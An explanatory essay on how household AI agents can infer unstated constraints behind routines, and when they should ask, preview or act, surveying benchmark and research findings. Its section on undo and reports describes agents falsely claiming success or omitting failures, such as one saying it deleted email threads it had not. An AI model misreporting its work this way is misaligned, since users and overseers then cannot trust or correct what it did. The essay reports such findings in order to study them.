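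In one scenario, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Connecting the AirPods does what the user asked, but stereo sends a different signal to each ear, so each listener might hear only part of the recording. The agent has to turn on Mono Audio, which sends the full sound to both earbuds. It also has to centre the balance, which is set far to the right and would leave the left earbud quiet. Turning on Mono Audio pauses the podcast, so the agent has to start it again. GPT-5 did all of this in eight steps, reading the audio settings before changing them.

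Most agents did worse. To find out why, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter studied 156 runs in which an agent met some requirements but missed others. In the AirPods scenario, agents tended to change the main setting and overlook another setting that it depends on. Across 11 models, 89% turned on Mono Audio, but only 11% also centred the balance.

Other agents acted without first checking the current setup. When a user wanted captions during a lecture, most agents turned them on for the phone, but the phone was playing through an Apple TV in the classroom, which has its own caption settings. In 73% of such scenarios, agents failed to check where the sound was going.

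Agents also often failed to consider whether a change should be temporary. One user wanted less on-screen motion while editing a video, and the calendar showed that the session would end in two hours. Agents turned on Reduce Motion, which affects the whole phone, and made no plan to turn it off. They made no plan to undo the change for 64% of the requests that implied a time limit. "Baby's down" implies one too, because the parents will want to use the speaker again at breakfast. These percentages come from runs that partly failed, so they show which mistakes are typical, not how likely an agent is to make one.

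The 48.3% is also a poor guide to performance on ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose the scenarios for their difficulty. A language model drafted each one and revised it to make an agent fail. The researchers kept it only if at least one leading model met every requirement, which shows that it is solvable, and at least one failed, which pushes the scores down. Agents could not ask the user anything, although a question might have settled some cases. A few scenarios depend on knowing the iPhone well, such as one in which the phone's language is Swahili, which Live Captions doesn't support.

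Newer models have a related weakness on a different test. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) compares what agents can find when asked directly with what they check unprompted. One question is whether Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist who died in March 2026, is alive. Another is which veteran British computer scientists could write a new foreword for a book, and an agent that doesn't check may suggest Hoare.

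At high reasoning effort, agents almost always answered the direct questions about deaths correctly. On the indirect requests, their accuracy was a median of 27.5 percentage points lower, and at low effort the gap was 40.5 points. In 13 of 15 setups, agents had never checked whether the person was alive in more than three quarters of these failures. GPT-5.4 ran no search on 58.5% of the indirect requests at low effort. At high effort, it ran searches on 97.5% of them and did better than the other seven models, so extra effort seems to help if the agent uses it to check.

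Phukan and colleagues kept only requests for which an agent without web search had named the dead person every time, so this test also selects for requests that agents are likely to get wrong. Stronger models have come out since, but Liu and colleagues found a similar gap with skills, and Feng and colleagues found one with remembered preferences.

### Reasoning from a light left at 10%

An agent can treat what the parents did as evidence of what they want. Suppose it is considering two possible purposes for "baby's down", letting the child sleep and saving energy, and begins by treating them as equally likely. It notices that the routine leaves the hall light at 10% instead of turning it off. Parents who want their child to sleep might well do that, so the agent gives it a probability of 0.6. Someone who wants to save energy would probably turn the light off, so the agent gives a 10% setting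 a probability of only 0.1. These numbers are invented. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

> P(sleep | light at 10%) = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.35 = 6/7

The probability of the first purpose has risen from 50% to about 86%.

Suppose the family also has a robot vacuum, which starts at nine every evening. It uses the same energy whenever it runs, so someone trying to save energy would have no reason to postpone it. If the purpose is sleep, the noise could wake the child. The agent can then conclude that the nine o'clock run probably conflicts with the routine, even though nobody has ever linked the two. Postponing the run until morning would barely inconvenience the family. The agent still needs to know where the vacuum runs, because one that cleans only the basement may be no problem.

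If the agent also thinks that heating set to 20°C is five times as likely under the first purpose as under the second, the odds rise from 6:1 to 30:1, as long as the two clues are independent once the purpose is known. The starting probabilities shouldn't be equal either, because the name "baby's down" already makes sleep much more likely.

The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to supply the list of purposes and the likelihoods. Researchers have looked for evidence in several places, each of which misses some of it.

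### What people have left undisturbed

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) starts from the idea that people have already arranged a home to suit themselves by the time a robot arrives. In its example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

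Their program reaches this conclusion by simulating the past. For each possible set of preferences *θ*, it considers every history *τ* that could have led to the room's present state *s*₀ and adds up the probabilities:

> *p*(*s*₀ | *θ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *θ*), over all histories *τ* that end in *s*₀

It then picks the preferences that make the present state most likely. If Alice didn't mind breaking vases, she would probably have walked straight through this one, so finding it intact would be surprising.

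Shah and colleagues tested their program in small simulated rooms, where it handled several cases that simpler methods got wrong. In one room, a toy train runs around a track. A robot that tried to avoid any change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. The program gave no weight to the train's position, which changes constantly, and left the train alone.

The program failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice never walked. She could not have broken it there, so the program couldn't infer her wishes from the vase's condition, and the robot went through it. The program didn't fail when it didn't know where Alice had started, because some of the routes she might have taken passed the vase.

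The parents have changed everything around the baby monitor for months, but it has still been on every night. This suggests that they want it on, much as the intact vase in Alice's way suggests that she wants it unbroken. The untouched smoke alarm is weaker evidence, like the vase she never walked past, because nobody has had a reason to touch it. A new battery in the alarm would be better evidence, since somebody would have had to fetch a ladder to fit it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a clean carpet beside a paved path suggests that people have deliberately kept off the carpet.

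The method needs a model of how the world changes and a list of features that might matter, both of which Shah and colleagues supplied by hand. It also assumes that the present state reflects what people want, but a lamp on the landing may have been out for a year because the family likes the dark or because nobody has bought a bulb.

### What the parents knew when they saved the routine

Suppose the robot vacuum arrived three months after the parents saved "baby's down". The routine doesn't stop the vacuum, but the parents couldn't have included a device they didn't own, so the omission doesn't suggest that they want it to run.

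Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this reasoning into a method. They treat an instruction as evidence of what its author wants, and they interpret it in light of the situations the author was planning for. The probability that someone writes the instruction *w̃* depends on how well it would have served their true aim *w*\* in the original environment *M̃*:

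> *P*(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M̃*) ∝ exp(*β* × the value, judged by *w*\*, of the behaviour that *w̃* produces in *M̃*)

The number *β* represents how good the author is at writing instructions. If two aims would have led to the same behaviour in the original environment, the instruction can't help the agent choose between them. For example, "quiet downstairs" and "quiet downstairs except for cleaning" would have led to the same behaviour each evening in a home without a vacuum.

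The researchers tested the method in a simulated world called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and she writes her instructions for maps that contain only grass, dirt and targets. The robot then encounters lava, which the instructions don't penalise, so if it follows them literally it may drive straight across. With the new method, the robot allows for the possibility that the designer would object to lava. It picks the route whose worst case is least bad, which takes it around the lava.

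The worst case for the nine o'clock vacuum run is a crying baby, so an equally cautious agent would keep the vacuum in its dock. But it might also leave a new humidifier off, even if moist air would help the child sleep. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would likewise avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They expect such a robot will have to ask its designer questions, although asking has drawbacks of its own.

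The method works less well when the agent can't tell that something is new. In a harder version of the test, the robot had to classify the terrain from raw sensor readings and could mistake lava for its target. Both the cautious robot and the literal one did worse. An agent that mistakes a fan heater's smart plug for a lamp would have a similar problem.

An agent could narrow down a user's aim by looking at the instructions they wrote for several settings. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines instructions that a designer wrote separately for different environments. If the parents had one version of "baby's down" at home and another at the grandmother's flat, an agent could look for a purpose that explains both.

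### Easier actions that people avoid

People also reveal constraints by not doing something that would have been convenient. Suppose the laundry is usually ready by nine, and the parents would start the washing machine on 30% of evenings if there were no baby in the house. If they don't start it on 20 evenings in a row, the probability of this happening by chance is 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250, so the agent has good reason to suspect that something is stopping them. If they would have started it on only 5% of evenings, the probability is 36%, and the agent has learned very little.

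Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this reasoning to find constraints on movement. Their program starts with a known goal, such as reaching a point by a short route. It calculates how likely a person with no constraints would be to take each path, giving better paths a higher probability. It then compares possible bans on particular places, actions or features, and adds to its list the one that rules out as much of the expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything the person did. It repeats these steps until another ban would hardly improve the fit.

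Sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor, and the program correctly inferred from their paths that something was in the middle. It also marked three empty places as forbidden. In a simulated grid, false constraints became less common with more demonstrations. The program never found one of the real constraints, a ban on moving diagonally away from the goal, because people would not have made that move anyway.

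A single exception can defeat the method, because the program never considers a ban that someone has broken. If the father once runs the washing machine at ten because the baby has been sick on her last clean sheet, the agent can at best learn a weaker rule. Scobee and Sastry hoped to relax the requirement that a ban never be broken. The program also needs to know the person's goal in advance, which is difficult in a home.

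Later research has kept much of this approach. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a penalty for long lists of constraints, which discourages a program from banning everything it hasn't seen. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still models behaviour by assuming that better paths are exponentially more likely.

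*Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) considers household robots that receive vague instructions such as "Prepare an apple". The robot has a few unlabelled recordings of earlier behaviour, each of which may show several habits at once. It must infer the preference that best fits the recordings, the instruction and its current surroundings together. Twenty recorded evenings might show that the parents leave the washing machine off, make tea at half past eight and avoid the creaky stair. The tea is irrelevant to the vacuum, but the other two habits suggest that noise matters.

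### Changes that users make afterwards

A correction is more direct evidence, because it shows a user rejecting a particular result. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, use corrections to improve a writing assistant. When a user makes more than minor changes to a draft, a language model writes a short description of the preference that best explains them, such as a liking for bullet points. The system stores this description with the context of the edit. For a new draft, it finds the descriptions from the most similar contexts, merges them and adds the result to the model's instructions, so the model needs no further training.

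The researchers tested their method on 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails. It left the user with less editing to do than several alternatives, measured by how many small pieces of text changed. But the user was GPT-4, following a fixed preference for each type of document. It edited every draft that didn't meet the preference and left the rest alone. Real people put up with small faults or fail to notice them, so an agent can't assume that they approve of whatever they leave unchanged.

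A description can also give the wrong reason for an edit. If the mother unmutes the living-room speaker every evening, a language model might record that she likes music after eight, when she is listening to the baby monitor. A log showing that no music was playing could help here. Silencing a smoke alarm is a more misleading correction. A father who does it three times while frying fish wants to stop a false alarm, and an agent that learned to keep the alarm off would be badly wrong. Corrections also come too late to teach an agent constraints such as keeping the smoke alarm on, because the first serious violation could be fatal.

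### Conditions that users state themselves

For a constraint as important as the smoke alarm, the parents would do better to state it directly. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AutoTap*, let users describe what must always or never be true, and a program writes the trigger-action rules. For instance, a user can specify that the window should always be closed while it is raining. The program translates this into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time:

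> G(raining → window closed)

Here G means "at all times". The program has to write two rules to guarantee that the window is closed whenever it rains. The first closes the window if it starts to rain, and the second closes it if somebody opens it during the rain. The program also tries to leave the devices' other behavior unchanged, so it doesn't keep the window shut on sunny days.

To design the form that users fill in, the researchers asked 71 owners of smart devices for ten conditions each. Nearly all the answers fitted one of seven templates. One person wrote, "The stove should always be off if no one is home." Among people who saw no examples, 40.6% of the conditions simply required one device to stay in one state, such as a fridge that is always on. Among those who saw examples, the share was 14.7%, and more of the conditions depended on circumstances. An agent might therefore get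 more useful answers from the parents if it showed them a few constraints from other families before asking about their own.

In a second study, 78 people tried to express desired behaviour either as conditions or as ordinary rules. Each person worked on seven of 14 tasks. On every task, people who used conditions were right more often, although the difference was statistically significant on only five. One task concerned a robot vacuum that got stuck on the curtain cord when the curtains were open. More than 55% of the people using conditions solved it, but fewer than 5% of those writing rules did, because they needed one rule for when the vacuum starts and another for when somebody opens the curtains. A common mistake was to specify that open curtains and a running vacuum should "always occur together", which would start the vacuum whenever anyone opened the curtains.

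The program produced working rules for 157 of the participants' 158 correct sets of conditions. The parents could use it to require that the monitor stay on whenever "baby's down" is active, and this requirement would also cover routines they add later. But they have to think of the condition first, and the system would need to know that the routine is still in effect. This approach also doesn't account for a device that fails to respond.

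### Several explanations for the same evidence

The earlier calculation gave the agent a choice of only two purposes and left out the mother's other possible reason for a dim light, finding the stairs. A 10% setting suits that purpose very well, so the agent might give it a likelihood of 0.9. If all three purposes start out equally likely, the result changes considerably:

| Purpose | Likelihood of a 10% light | Probability afterwards | Does the vacuum conflict with it? |
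|---|---|---|---|
| Let the child sleep | 0.6 | 37.5% | Yes |
| Save energy | 0.1 | 6.25% | No |
| Light the stairs | 0.9 | 56.25% | No |

Sleep is still six times as likely as saving energy, but changing only the list of explanations has lowered the probability that the vacuum conflicts with the routine from 86% to 37.5%. The calculation also assumes that the parents have a single purpose, though the dim light may well serve two.

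The parents may leave the washing machine off in the evening because of the baby, because electricity is cheaper after midnight, or because a neighbour has complained. All three explanations fit the 20 quiet evenings, but they have different implications for the vacuum. If the neighbour is the reason, the vacuum should stay off even when the baby is at her grandmother's. If the reason is the price of electricity, the vacuum's noise doesn't matter. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of goals and constraints can explain the same behaviour. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming they know the goal and looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the rest of the behaviour.

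Mistaken beliefs can also explain what people do. According to *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), a few observed actions often fit more than one set of preferences, because the person may have been wrong about the facts or biased. For example, if the parents don't run the washing machine in the evening because they wrongly believe it is broken, leaving it off is not evidence that they want to avoid noise.

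Shah and colleagues' program had this problem in a room with a battery-powered toy train. The train was running, and one of the room's two batteries was gone. The program inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries, because the two preferences were "nearly indistinguishable" given the state of the room. It then correctly put the other battery in the train. In a room without a train, the mistaken inference that Alice didn't want batteries might lead a robot to get rid of them.

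More evidence helps only if the explanations predict different things. Another 20 evenings with the baby at home would add almost nothing, but one evening when she is away could be much more informative. If the parents run the washing machine at nine that night, the neighbour and the price of electricity become less likely explanations.

### Keeping an inferred constraint open to correction

A wrong constraint can go unnoticed for a long time because it usually keeps something from happening. If the agent needlessly cancels the vacuum every evening, the parents may notice only the dusty floor and blame the vacuum.

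It helps if the agent records its conclusions in a form that people can read. Gao and colleagues store preferences as short descriptions partly so that users can view and change them. *SkillFusion* (2026) uses a language model to infer constraints from the scripts inside agents' skills. The model has to point to the evidence in the code for each constraint, and to mark the constraint as uncertain if its type or the situations it applies to are unclear. A household agent could keep a similar note:

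An agent could infer that a routine rules out vacuuming while the baby is asleep from 20 evenings when the hall light was dim and the washing machine was off. It would still be uncertain whether the constraint applies to afternoon naps.

If the father knows that his daughter sleeps through anything, he can delete the note in a few seconds. Without the evidence, he would find it harder to tell whether the agent had misunderstood or had noticed something he hadn't.

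Tests may encourage agents to infer too much. *Keep It InMind* (2026) has 125 tasks, mostly on health and safety, in which an agent has to connect something it remembers with a request. The paper acknowledges that an agent could warn too often without lowering its score, because the scoring rewards making the connection but doesn't penalize overeagerness. It leaves for future work the cases that would reveal this problem, where the agent should do nothing special. A home test would also need such cases, such as a request to run the vacuum on an evening when the baby is away.

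An inferred constraint can also conflict with what the user asks for now. The preferences that Shah and colleagues' program infers usually favour leaving things as they are, while most instructions call for a change. The researchers added the inferred preferences to the instructed goal, with an adjustable weight, and suggested that a robot could instead tell the user about the conflict. If the mother says "start the vacuum" at nine o'clock, she probably knows that her daughter is asleep, so her request is much stronger evidence of what she wants than a dim light is.

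The agent then has to decide how much to learn from her request. If guests are on their way, the request is an exception, and the constraint should still apply tomorrow. If she starts the vacuum at nine all week, the agent should probably drop the constraint. Constraints that protect people from serious harm should require stronger evidence before the agent drops them. An agent could reasonably forget a rule about the vacuum after she overrides it on a few evenings, but it should not drop a rule that keeps the smoke alarm on just because somebody has silenced the alarm three times.

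## When should an agent ask, preview or act at once?

An agent that can't work out what "baby's down" means can ask the parents. But answering takes them a moment, and a question spoken aloud outside the nursery could wake the child. Yao and colleagues trained a parser to consider the burden a question puts on the user, using the IFTTT titles that other parsers get wrong when they read a title once and guess.

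### A parser that pays for each question

The parser uses learned rules, called policies, to choose each step. A high-level policy picks which of the four slots to fill, and a low-level policy for that slot either predicts a value or asks the user. During training, a correct slot adds 1 to the reward, a wrong one subtracts 1 and each question subtracts β. The high-level policy receives the total reward for the slot it picked. Yao and colleagues also tried penalties of 0.4 and 0.5 but settled on β = 0.3, because larger penalties led to fewer questions but lower accuracy.

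An agent can ask fewer questions by starting with the one that settles the most. For "record to evernote", a version of the agent that follows a fixed order asks which service starts the rule, which event in that service, and what should happen next. The full version asks about the event first. The user answers "If I like a tweet", which also identifies the service, so two questions are enough. Similarly, in a home, "Do you mean the bedtime routine?" could settle four devices, while "Which light?" settles only one.

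Yao and colleagues compared five parsers. The rule-based one asked whenever its confidence in a slot was below 0.85, and the supervised one learned when to ask from the rule-based parser's behaviour. The simulated users answered with IFTTT's own descriptions, paraphrases of them and other people's titles. The human test used only titles that were vague in three or four slots.

| Parser | Whole rule correct, simulated users, all titles | Questions per title | Whole rule correct, human users, vaguest titles | Questions per title |
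|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 37.4% | 0 | 20.6% | 0 |
| Rule-based | 76.1% | 3.9 | 51.8% | 2.8 |
| Supervised | 80.9% | 2.0 | 43.3% | 2.6 |
| Two-level, fixed order | 88.1% | 2.3 | 58.1% | 2.3 |
| Two-level, learned order | 89.4% | 2.1 | 63.4% | 2.2 |

Asking helped every parser, and the two-level design gained more accuracy per question than the rule-based one. But on the vaguest titles, the best parser's accuracy was 87.8% with simulated users and only 63.4% with people. Part of the gap may come from the human test's limit of one question per slot. The parser also had trouble with typos such as "recievied" and with phrases that weren't in its training data. A current language model would interpret most of those correctly.

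The human test was also easier than real use because the two students who answered the questions, in 496 conversations, already knew IFTTT and could see the correct rule.

The parser also asked an average of 1.2 questions about titles that were clear in all four slots. The questions raised its accuracy on these titles from 80.1% to 94.9%, but they interrupted users over requests that most human readers had understood.

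### How sure is sure enough?

The same rewards give a simple rule for a single decision. It is a simplification and doesn't appear in Yao and colleagues' paper. Suppose the agent's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, and an error costs *L* instead of 1. Acting at once is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. If an answer always resolves the doubt, asking is worth 1 − β. The agent should ask when asking is worth more:

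> 1 − β > *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − β/(1 + *L*)

With β = 0.3 and *L* = 1, the threshold is 0.85, the same value Yao and colleagues chose for the rule-based parser using validation data. If an error is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.97.

Suppose *L* is 1 for the hall lamp and 9 for the front door lock, and the agent is 90% sure about both. Acting on the lamp is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is more than the 0.7 from asking. Acting on the lock is worth 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which is less. The agent should dim the lamp at once and ask only about the lock.

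Small doubts also add up across a routine. If the agent is 96% sure of each of four actions, and the errors are independent, it has an 84.9% chance of getting them all right. The routine falls just below the 0.85 threshold, even though each action clears it. If a single mistake would spoil the evening, one question covering all four actions would be worth asking.

The rule assumes that answers are always clear, but some in the human test were not. If the agent will be right with probability *r* after hearing the answer, the threshold falls to *r* − β/(1 + *L*). With *r* = 0.9, that is 0.75 for the lamp and 0.87 for the lock. An agent that often misunderstands answers has less reason to ask, though for the lock it might do better to do nothing.

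The rule also depends on calibration, meaning that guesses the agent makes with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Suppose the agent reports 98% confidence about the lock but is right only 80% of the time. It will act without asking, at an average value of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, when a question would have been worth 0.7. An underconfident agent will ask needlessly about the lamp every night. Personal names tend to make agents overconfident, because a model's confidence may come from what "movie night" usually means, without any evidence of what it means in this house.

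In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise fixed confidence thresholds because they must be tuned for each task. Their method weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort of answering it. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar comparison in more detail. For an ambiguous question, a language model proposes and scores five possible meanings, then drafts five clarifying questions. The system asks the best one only if its estimated value, minus a penalty for length, exceeds the value of answering immediately. Messages up to a set word count carry no penalty, and the penalty for longer ones rises with their length. A weakness is that the same model does all the estimating. If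 the household's meaning isn't among the five proposed, the system may underestimate the value of asking.

Some uncertainty doesn't affect what the agent should do. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures the value of a fact by how much worse the agent's plan could be without it, and uses facts that don't change the plan as controls. It matters whether the baby is napping or asleep for the night, because that affects how long the settings should last. Asking whether the baby had a bottle before falling asleep would only annoy the user, because the answer wouldn't change what the four devices should do.

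### Looking before asking

An agent can sometimes resolve an unclear request by checking which devices are in the home. If somebody says the living room is hot and the room has only a fan, the agent can turn on the fan, but if there is also an air conditioner, it may have to ask which one to use. *SMH-Bench*, published in June 2026, tests this judgement alongside other smart-home skills in homes with up to 135 devices.

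Its 13 models ran in two settings. In Direct Reasoning (DR), the model receives a description of the whole home, including every device's current state and accepted commands, and must respond in one go. As an Environment-Interactive Agent (EIA), the model starts with only a list of rooms and devices. It has to look up states and commands with tools, and it sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The table gives success rates for three of the stronger models.

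| Model | Setting | Ambiguous requests | Automation | Personal memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | DR | 72.7% | 70.7% | 88.0% |
| | EIA | 92.0% | 64.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DR | 61.3% | 68.7% | 77.0% |
| | EIA | 91.3% | 68.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | DR | 78.0% | 65.3% | 75.0% |
| | EIA | 84.7% | 49.3% | 74.0% |

Sonnet had information about the home in both settings, so access to that information doesn't explain its rise from 61.3% to 91.3% on ambiguous requests. The settings differed in how the model received the information and gave its answer. In DR, it had to label each response as an action or a clarifying question and write it in a strict format. Across all task types, its DR errors included 46 cases where it acted when it should have asked, 14 where it asked when it should have acted, and 58 failed requests or unreadable outputs.

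With DR, Sonnet handled 76.0% of ambiguous requests in the simplest homes but only 44.4% in medium ones and 50.0% in the most complex. With EIA, it handled at least 86.7% in all three groups. Looking up a few relevant facts may be easier than finding them in a long description. The comparison supports letting an agent check the home step by step, but it doesn't show how many questions to the user these checks could replace.

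Inspecting devices or asking questions first can leave a task unfinished. In one task, the user wanted suitable lights, air conditioning and music to make a reception room feel welcoming. The agent found four lights, spent six more tool calls inspecting devices, and reached its ten-call limit after adjusting one light. In another, the user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on whenever sensors detected someone. The agent inspected the sensors, stopped to ask about the available ones, and never created the rule.

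Cameras and microphones can settle other doubts. An agent that can see where the user is pointing doesn't need to ask what "Turn that off" refers to. *OmniSmartHome* shows that models don't always use such evidence well. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the right device 95.3% of the time when users named it, 76.4% when they pointed, and 72.4% when they said something like "my room", which requires knowing who is speaking. In an analysis of four other models, many failures on requests like "my room" occurred because the agent never looked up any information about the user. Some agents also attributed a refrigerator's alarm to a microwave without checking either appliance. If the parents mean different things by "movie night", an agent that checks whose voice it hears could avoid asking which one is meant.

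### Too few questions, and some of the wrong ones

An agent has to ask about plans that sensors can't detect, such as a grandmother's visit at nine. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between details that an agent can infer from a user's history and details that only the user can supply. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can identify the restaurant from past reservations but has to ask for the time and the number of guests.

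The researchers gave seven agents 130 such tasks on a simulated iPhone, with a history of 3,051 events and a simulated user who answered only what the agent asked. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got everything right in only 47.7% of the tasks. It obtained 44.2% of the details it needed to ask about, the highest share of any agent. It messaged the user about once every three tasks, although 58.5% of the tasks needed at least one answer.

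Between 60% and 77% of the agents' requests for information produced a necessary new detail. The rest were repeats, irrelevant, or about something the history already showed. A separate clarification phase led the agents to ask more questions and complete more tasks, but a larger share of the questions were unnecessary. Ning and colleagues tried to choose details that differed from the apps' default settings, so an agent that guessed without asking was less likely to succeed than it might be in ordinary use.

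Users' complaints also suggest that agents ask too little, though they are weak evidence. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to find 6,623 reports of failures in Reddit posts about AI agents. In 276 of them, an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, and in 81 it asked when it should have gone ahead. But people are more likely to post about a deleted file than about a tiresome question, and many of the posts concern programming. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, how often a type of failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it.

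How much a question disturbs the parents also depends on how the agent asks it. A silent message on the mother's phone is less disruptive than a voice in the hall, but she may not see it for an hour. The agent could do the harmless actions at once, send the message about the door, and leave the lock as it is until she answers. If nobody answers, it should tell her that the door is still unlocked, since she may assume otherwise.

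### Previews, simulated runs and checkpoints

A question works only if the agent has noticed its own doubt. Other measures can catch mistakes that the agent is confident about:

| Measure | What it can catch | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Preview of the plan | A wrong device or setting | An action or exception missing from the list |
| Simulated run | An invalid command or a clash with another routine | A valid plan that the parents don't want |
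| Checkpoint during a run | An early mistake, before later steps build on it | Harm already done |
| Undo | A mistake that somebody notices | Effects outside the devices, such as a crying baby |
| Report afterwards | An action that failed | A successful action on the wrong device |

A preview of "baby's down" could list the four actions on the mother's phone. She might see "mute the living-room speaker" and remember that it plays the monitor's sound. She is less likely to notice that the vacuum is missing from the list. People may also misread previews, as many of Zhang and colleagues' participants misread the rule repairs that the tools proposed. It might help to also show the consequences of the commands, such as "You won't hear the monitor downstairs."

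A simulated run tries the plan on a virtual copy of the home. SMH-Bench's simulator, for example, rejects a brightness above 100% or a command that a device doesn't support. Simulating the whole evening could also show that the night schedule will lower the heating at ten, but the agent would still need to know that the parents want the room kept warm.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents, and seven disliked checking only at the end. When participants spotted a wrong result, they usually went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers used this pattern to write a formula for a task's expected duration, based on the probability of an error at each step and the time needed to check, find, correct and redo. A program then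 picks the points where the user should check the agent's work to minimize that duration.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred checkpoints.

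The trials in this comparison all contained an error, so the saving doesn't apply to runs without one. The tasks also had 8 to 16 steps, each of which took 10 to 20 seconds to redo. "Baby's down" has four steps that finish almost at once, so stopping halfway would save almost no time. Zhou and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, two extensions that would suit this routine better: a review of the plan before the agent starts and compulsory checks before high-stakes actions.

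Participants wanted more checks on important tasks, such as planning a trip, and fewer on tasks they considered trivial. But many thought filling a shopping cart was easy, although agents often failed at it. Parents might make the same mistake and approve a routine without checking it because it only involves lights and a speaker.

### Undo needs a truthful report

Being able to undo an action reduces the loss from an error, *L*, and so makes it more reasonable to act at once. SMH-Bench includes some requests that require undoing an action. In one, the agent changes the direction of a fan in a bedroom, and the user then tells it to leave that room alone and turn on the fan in the boy's room. The agent has to restore the first fan's old setting as well as turn on the second fan, so it needs to have saved that setting.

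But parents can undo only what they know about. Mittal and colleagues' survey participants considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice, and false accounts of what an agent had done made up 10.3% of the failures in the Reddit posts. The smart-home assistants that confirmed commands they hadn't carried out are an example. *HINTBench* (2026) counts a report as false if the agent calls an action complete when the tool returned a failed, partial or unknown result.

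Some agents give a false report because they don't check the result. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes two cases in which an agent's closing message contradicted what was then on the screen, such as a status still marked as pending. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar problem in their first study, where an agent logged that it had clicked July 4th but the screen showed July 9th.

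Other agents have clear evidence of failure and still report success. In one case in *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of Gmail requests without deleting anything, then said it had deleted every eligible thread. A report can also mislead by omission. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the songs a user wanted on Spotify but gave up on removing others, and mentioned only the additions. If an assistant said "The hall light is at 10% and the speaker is muted", the parents might not notice that it hadn't mentioned the door.

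A completed step may also fail to produce the result that the agent announces. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a program's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user that all the results would now appear, but the program's search page still requested 100. In that study, 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the work had achieved.

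Agents can also reach a goal and fail to report it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents in simulated environments and found that one model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached its goal in 399 runs but didn't report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. In a home, an agent that doesn't recognise that a routine is finished might keep changing things.

A household agent could avoid many of these errors by basing its report on each device's state after acting, as a Home Assistant script can. If the state is unknown, the agent can say "I sent the command but the lock hasn't responded," which gives the father a reason to check. Reading the state wouldn't reveal that the lock is now on the garden shed, so the report should also name the device and its location. Tests need to check reports separately from actions. SMH-Bench judges device control by comparing the home before and after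 the run, so an agent could pass while telling the user something false.

### Making one answer last

If the agent saves the user's answer, one question can prevent wrong guesses on many later evenings. Suppose the answer stays correct for *N* evenings, and without it the agent would make the same kind of guess each time, with nobody correcting it. The agent should then ask on the first evening if its confidence is below 1 − β/(*N*(1 + *L*)), which is 0.995 for the lamp, with β = 0.3, *L* = 1 and *N* = 30. When an answer will hold for a month, the agent should therefore ask about almost any doubt once, even if the same question wouldn't be worth asking for a single evening.

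When a user approves an action, the agent has to save what the approval covers, who gave it and when. If the mother agrees that "baby's down" should also mute the new soundbar, the record should tie her approval to that routine. Otherwise the agent might mute the soundbar during "movie night". Approval also covers only the specific action, so permission to lock the front door doesn't let the agent unlock it in the morning.

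Saved answers can also go out of date. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) compares agents that ask before acting, agents that learn from corrections afterwards, and agents that do both. Asking first gave much better results on the first interaction. But when users' preferences changed, agents that only asked first rarely asked again, because the saved answer made the request seem unambiguous. Agents that also received corrections adapted quickly.

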